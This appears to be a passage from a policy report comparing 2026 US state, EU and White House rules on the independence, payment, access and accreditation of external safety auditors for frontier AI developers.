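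The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped one audit might save as much as it would pay in penalties. The embarrassment of being sued for avoiding a safety audit is probably a larger deterrent than the fine. In the EU, where the limit is 3% of revenue, a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million.

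New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the same basic template as the Illinois law and California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act and SB 53 require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but Cooley (2026) points out that neither requires an independent audit.

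### California's two new laws

In September 2026 California passed two laws about evaluators themselves. Neither orders an AI company to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" and requires the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria by 1 January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from operational or managerial control by the companies it assesses. A designated evaluator may charge those companies market-rate fees if the amount does not depend on the findings. It must also report every year on funding changes that affect its independence.

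*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary for companies. One incentive to take part is that if someone sues a developer for harm, a court may treat an audit done to the scheme's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

AB 1405 is stricter but covers less. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon would often fall outside that definition, as would most of METR's research.

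A registered auditor may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not judge its own earlier work. Anyone who held a job in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit may not work on it. Individual auditors may not discuss a job with the company while auditing it. If METR's study of Anthropic had been a covered audit in 2029, the evaluator in job talks would have had to leave the team or end the talks.

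An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that clause, and its absence is a serious weakness because an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company within days of finishing the audit.

The law also treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules are detailed, and a board can take away accountants' licences. But the Sarbanes-Oxley bans on consulting apply to audits of listed companies' accounts, and the rules for other assurance work are looser. A large accounting firm might therefore audit a developer's safety controls while selling it unrelated advice, whereas a smaller evaluator without an accounting licence would have to justify the same arrangement under the stricter state test.

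### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord sets out four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

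*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the companies' promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on whether their controls "are operating as intended". The accord doesn't define "independent" or assign anyone to choose the auditor, so the choice stays with the company. It also doesn't cover payment, access or publication. A board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord doesn't give the committee the power to hire the auditor. That power is what makes an audit committee useful under Sarbanes-Oxley.

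A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might still face a case for deceiving consumers, but the word "independent" is vague enough to make such a case difficult.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but Sullivan's argument is still good. A thorough audit takes longer and costs more, and a buyer that only needs to say it had an audit has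 no reason to pay the difference.

The argument for the accord is that it covers all six companies at once, while most of the state rules have yet to take effect. It also leaves room for stronger rules, since the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". The administration's task force has since set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A deadline makes it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it doesn't make the auditor independent.

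| Instrument | Who selects | Who pays | Barred ties | Guaranteed access | Publication | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (in force, voluntary) | Developer | Silent | Managerial, financial or operational influence | Adequate access and information; 20 business days | Summary by the developer where needed | Fines only for breaking the AI Act itself |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Developer, if it wants an evaluator | Developer may, at market rates | Operational or managerial dependence; pay tied to results | Silent | Silent on individual findings | Loss of designation |
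| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Silent | Silent; reasonable pay allowed | Relationships likely to impair independence; self-review; job talks during the audit; some jobs in the past 12 months | Silent; auditor must report gaps | Report to the developer; silent on the public | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Financial interest either way; pay tied to results | All materials reasonably necessary | Redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
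| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No audit duty | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | None for audits |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | Silent | Silent | "Independent", undefined | Silent | Silent | None |

None of the rules in the table bars a developer from both choosing and paying its evaluator. The American rules that mention payment let the developer pay, just as Sarbanes-Oxley lets a company pay its financial auditor. But Sarbanes-Oxley also requires an independent committee to choose the auditor, provides for inspectors to re-check finished audits, and limits how long the same people may audit the same company. The American rules that let the developer pay include none of these safeguards.

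### Who should accredit evaluators

Accreditation means that a higher body checks whether an evaluator is competent and follows the rules. At present, customers mostly rely on reputation. Shea Brown, who heads the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that he would build accreditation first. Sullivan told Fathom that accreditors should oversee audit firms because people will always suspect a paid auditor of bias.

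Private accreditors already work this way in other industries, and they could start sooner than a new agency. However, audit firms usually pay for accreditation, so the accreditor depends on the firms it checks much as an auditor depends on its client. If several accreditors compete, a firm can choose the most lenient. Existing accreditation for AI also mostly concerns management systems, including whether a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records. It does not show whether an audit firm can find a hidden flaw in a model.

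A state register is more neutral but can involve little scrutiny. Under AB 1405, an auditor registers by submitting its details, any certifications and a description of its procedures. It takes no test, and the state must declare that registration is not an endorsement. Officials can investigate after a complaint, but the people best placed to complain are the auditor's own staff and the client, and a client has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. The designation in SB 813 is closer to a licence because the agency has to judge an applicant's expertise.

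Governments could also do the evaluations themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, argued that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. This would remove the fee, but it would also give the work to bodies like CAISI, which has little money and whose reports the White House has stopped. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would do little to constrain developers.

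Specialists in each field should probably write the tests of competence, because a state official is unlikely to know how to judge a biologist's competence. A public body should issue the licence and recheck a random sample of finished evaluations, since Gujarat's certified auditors kept reporting inaccurate readings until someone began checking them. Compulsory fees could pay for this arrangement. The EU's AI Office seems better placed to be that public body than the state agencies, because it already has staff who work on general-purpose models, whereas Illinois assigns its law to the state's emergency management agency.

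Political control would remain a danger even for an overseer with fixed terms and guaranteed fees, because politicians can remove those protections. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the members of the accounting board, and in 2025 it pushed out the board's chair while some members of Congress tried to abolish the board.

### Rules that companies helped to write

Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from groups including Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI. The X Radio reports that the changes clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens cannot sue under the act. In California, the working groups that advise on SB 813's criteria must include engineers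 from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

People understandably worry when a company helps define a qualified auditor, because the company can favour the kind it already uses and knows better than any legislator which small changes in wording will matter. Even engineers from rival companies share an interest in cheap audits and limited access for auditors.

The opposing view is that rules written without the companies would be unworkable or would never pass. The companies' advice on security is useful here, as it is in designing a single review. SB 813 also shows how compromise can win votes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a version with a new state commission by 31 votes to 7. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), nobody in the Senate voted against the final version in August, and the Assembly passed it by 67 to 6. The commission had been removed by then, though other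 changes may also have won votes.

The drafts give mixed evidence of capture. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. Legislators removed this provision, which would have been valuable protection for AI companies. But they also removed the commission, which would have published both minimum standards and more demanding ones for audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a mid-2026 version. Removing the commission benefits both developers and weak evaluators.

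Organizations other than AI companies also have an interest in the bills. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder whose money originally came from eBay's founder, supported both California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework". The California Chamber of Commerce, however, strongly opposed AB 1405 as premature, Citizen Portal reports, arguing that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust".

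The Chamber's point about standards was reasonable, since the act requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But waiting for standards can slow their development, because a profession usually develops them by doing the work and arguing about it. Auditors have until 2029, when registration starts, to agree on some.

Company support is therefore a poor test of a law, and examining what each amendment does is more useful. Letting a developer keep confidential documents on its own premises protects a real interest and does little harm to the audit. Letting auditors take a job with the company the day after an audit makes their verdict less credible without protecting any secrets. A legislature could make such differences easier to see by publishing which organisation asked for each amendment.

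A developer can comply with Illinois's law by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord would not qualify. Congress could still override the state law, and Skadden notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

### When strict rules leave nobody to choose

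The pool of evaluators is already small, and each tie that a law forbids shrinks it further. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" in such a young field.

How much smaller depends heavily on whether the ban covers ties to one developer or to all of them. Suppose that ten organisations can test a model's skill in biology, and that each has a 30% chance of a forbidden tie to any one developer. A ban on ties to the company under review leaves about seven. If there are five frontier developers and the ban covers all of them, the share that remains is

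(1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.17,

or fewer than two of the ten. The true number would probably be higher, because ties tend to cluster. An evaluator with one corporate client often has several, while others refuse them all. But the calculation explains why a rule that sounds only slightly broader can empty the field.

A developer could also exploit a strict rule by offering small consulting contracts to the evaluators it fears most, because any evaluator that accepted would disqualify itself. Under the European code, a developer that then searched and found nobody qualified could go ahead without an outside evaluation. A similar problem arises in auditing without anyone intending it. After Andersen's collapse, four large firms were left to audit most big companies, and a company that buys consulting from three of them cannot easily dismiss the fourth as its auditor.

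Illinois has tried to keep the pool of eligible auditors wide. An audit firm needs experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not have to employ them permanently, so an accounting firm could bring in the specialists it lacks. This adds more firms than experts, though, because the firms would all hire from the same small group. The outside experts' ties to AI developers would also matter as much as the firm's own.

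A legal duty to have audits should attract new evaluators, since people will train for work they know will exist. That takes years, which is a fair argument for phasing in the independence rules. Bans on ownership and on pay that depends on results could apply at once, because they exclude few good evaluators. Longer cooling-off periods and bans on ties to rival developers could follow as the field grows. Until then, a public body could grant a waiver for a particular expert, publish the reason and set an end date. If developers could grant the waivers themselves, they would probably use them to choose friendly evaluators, claiming that no one else was available.
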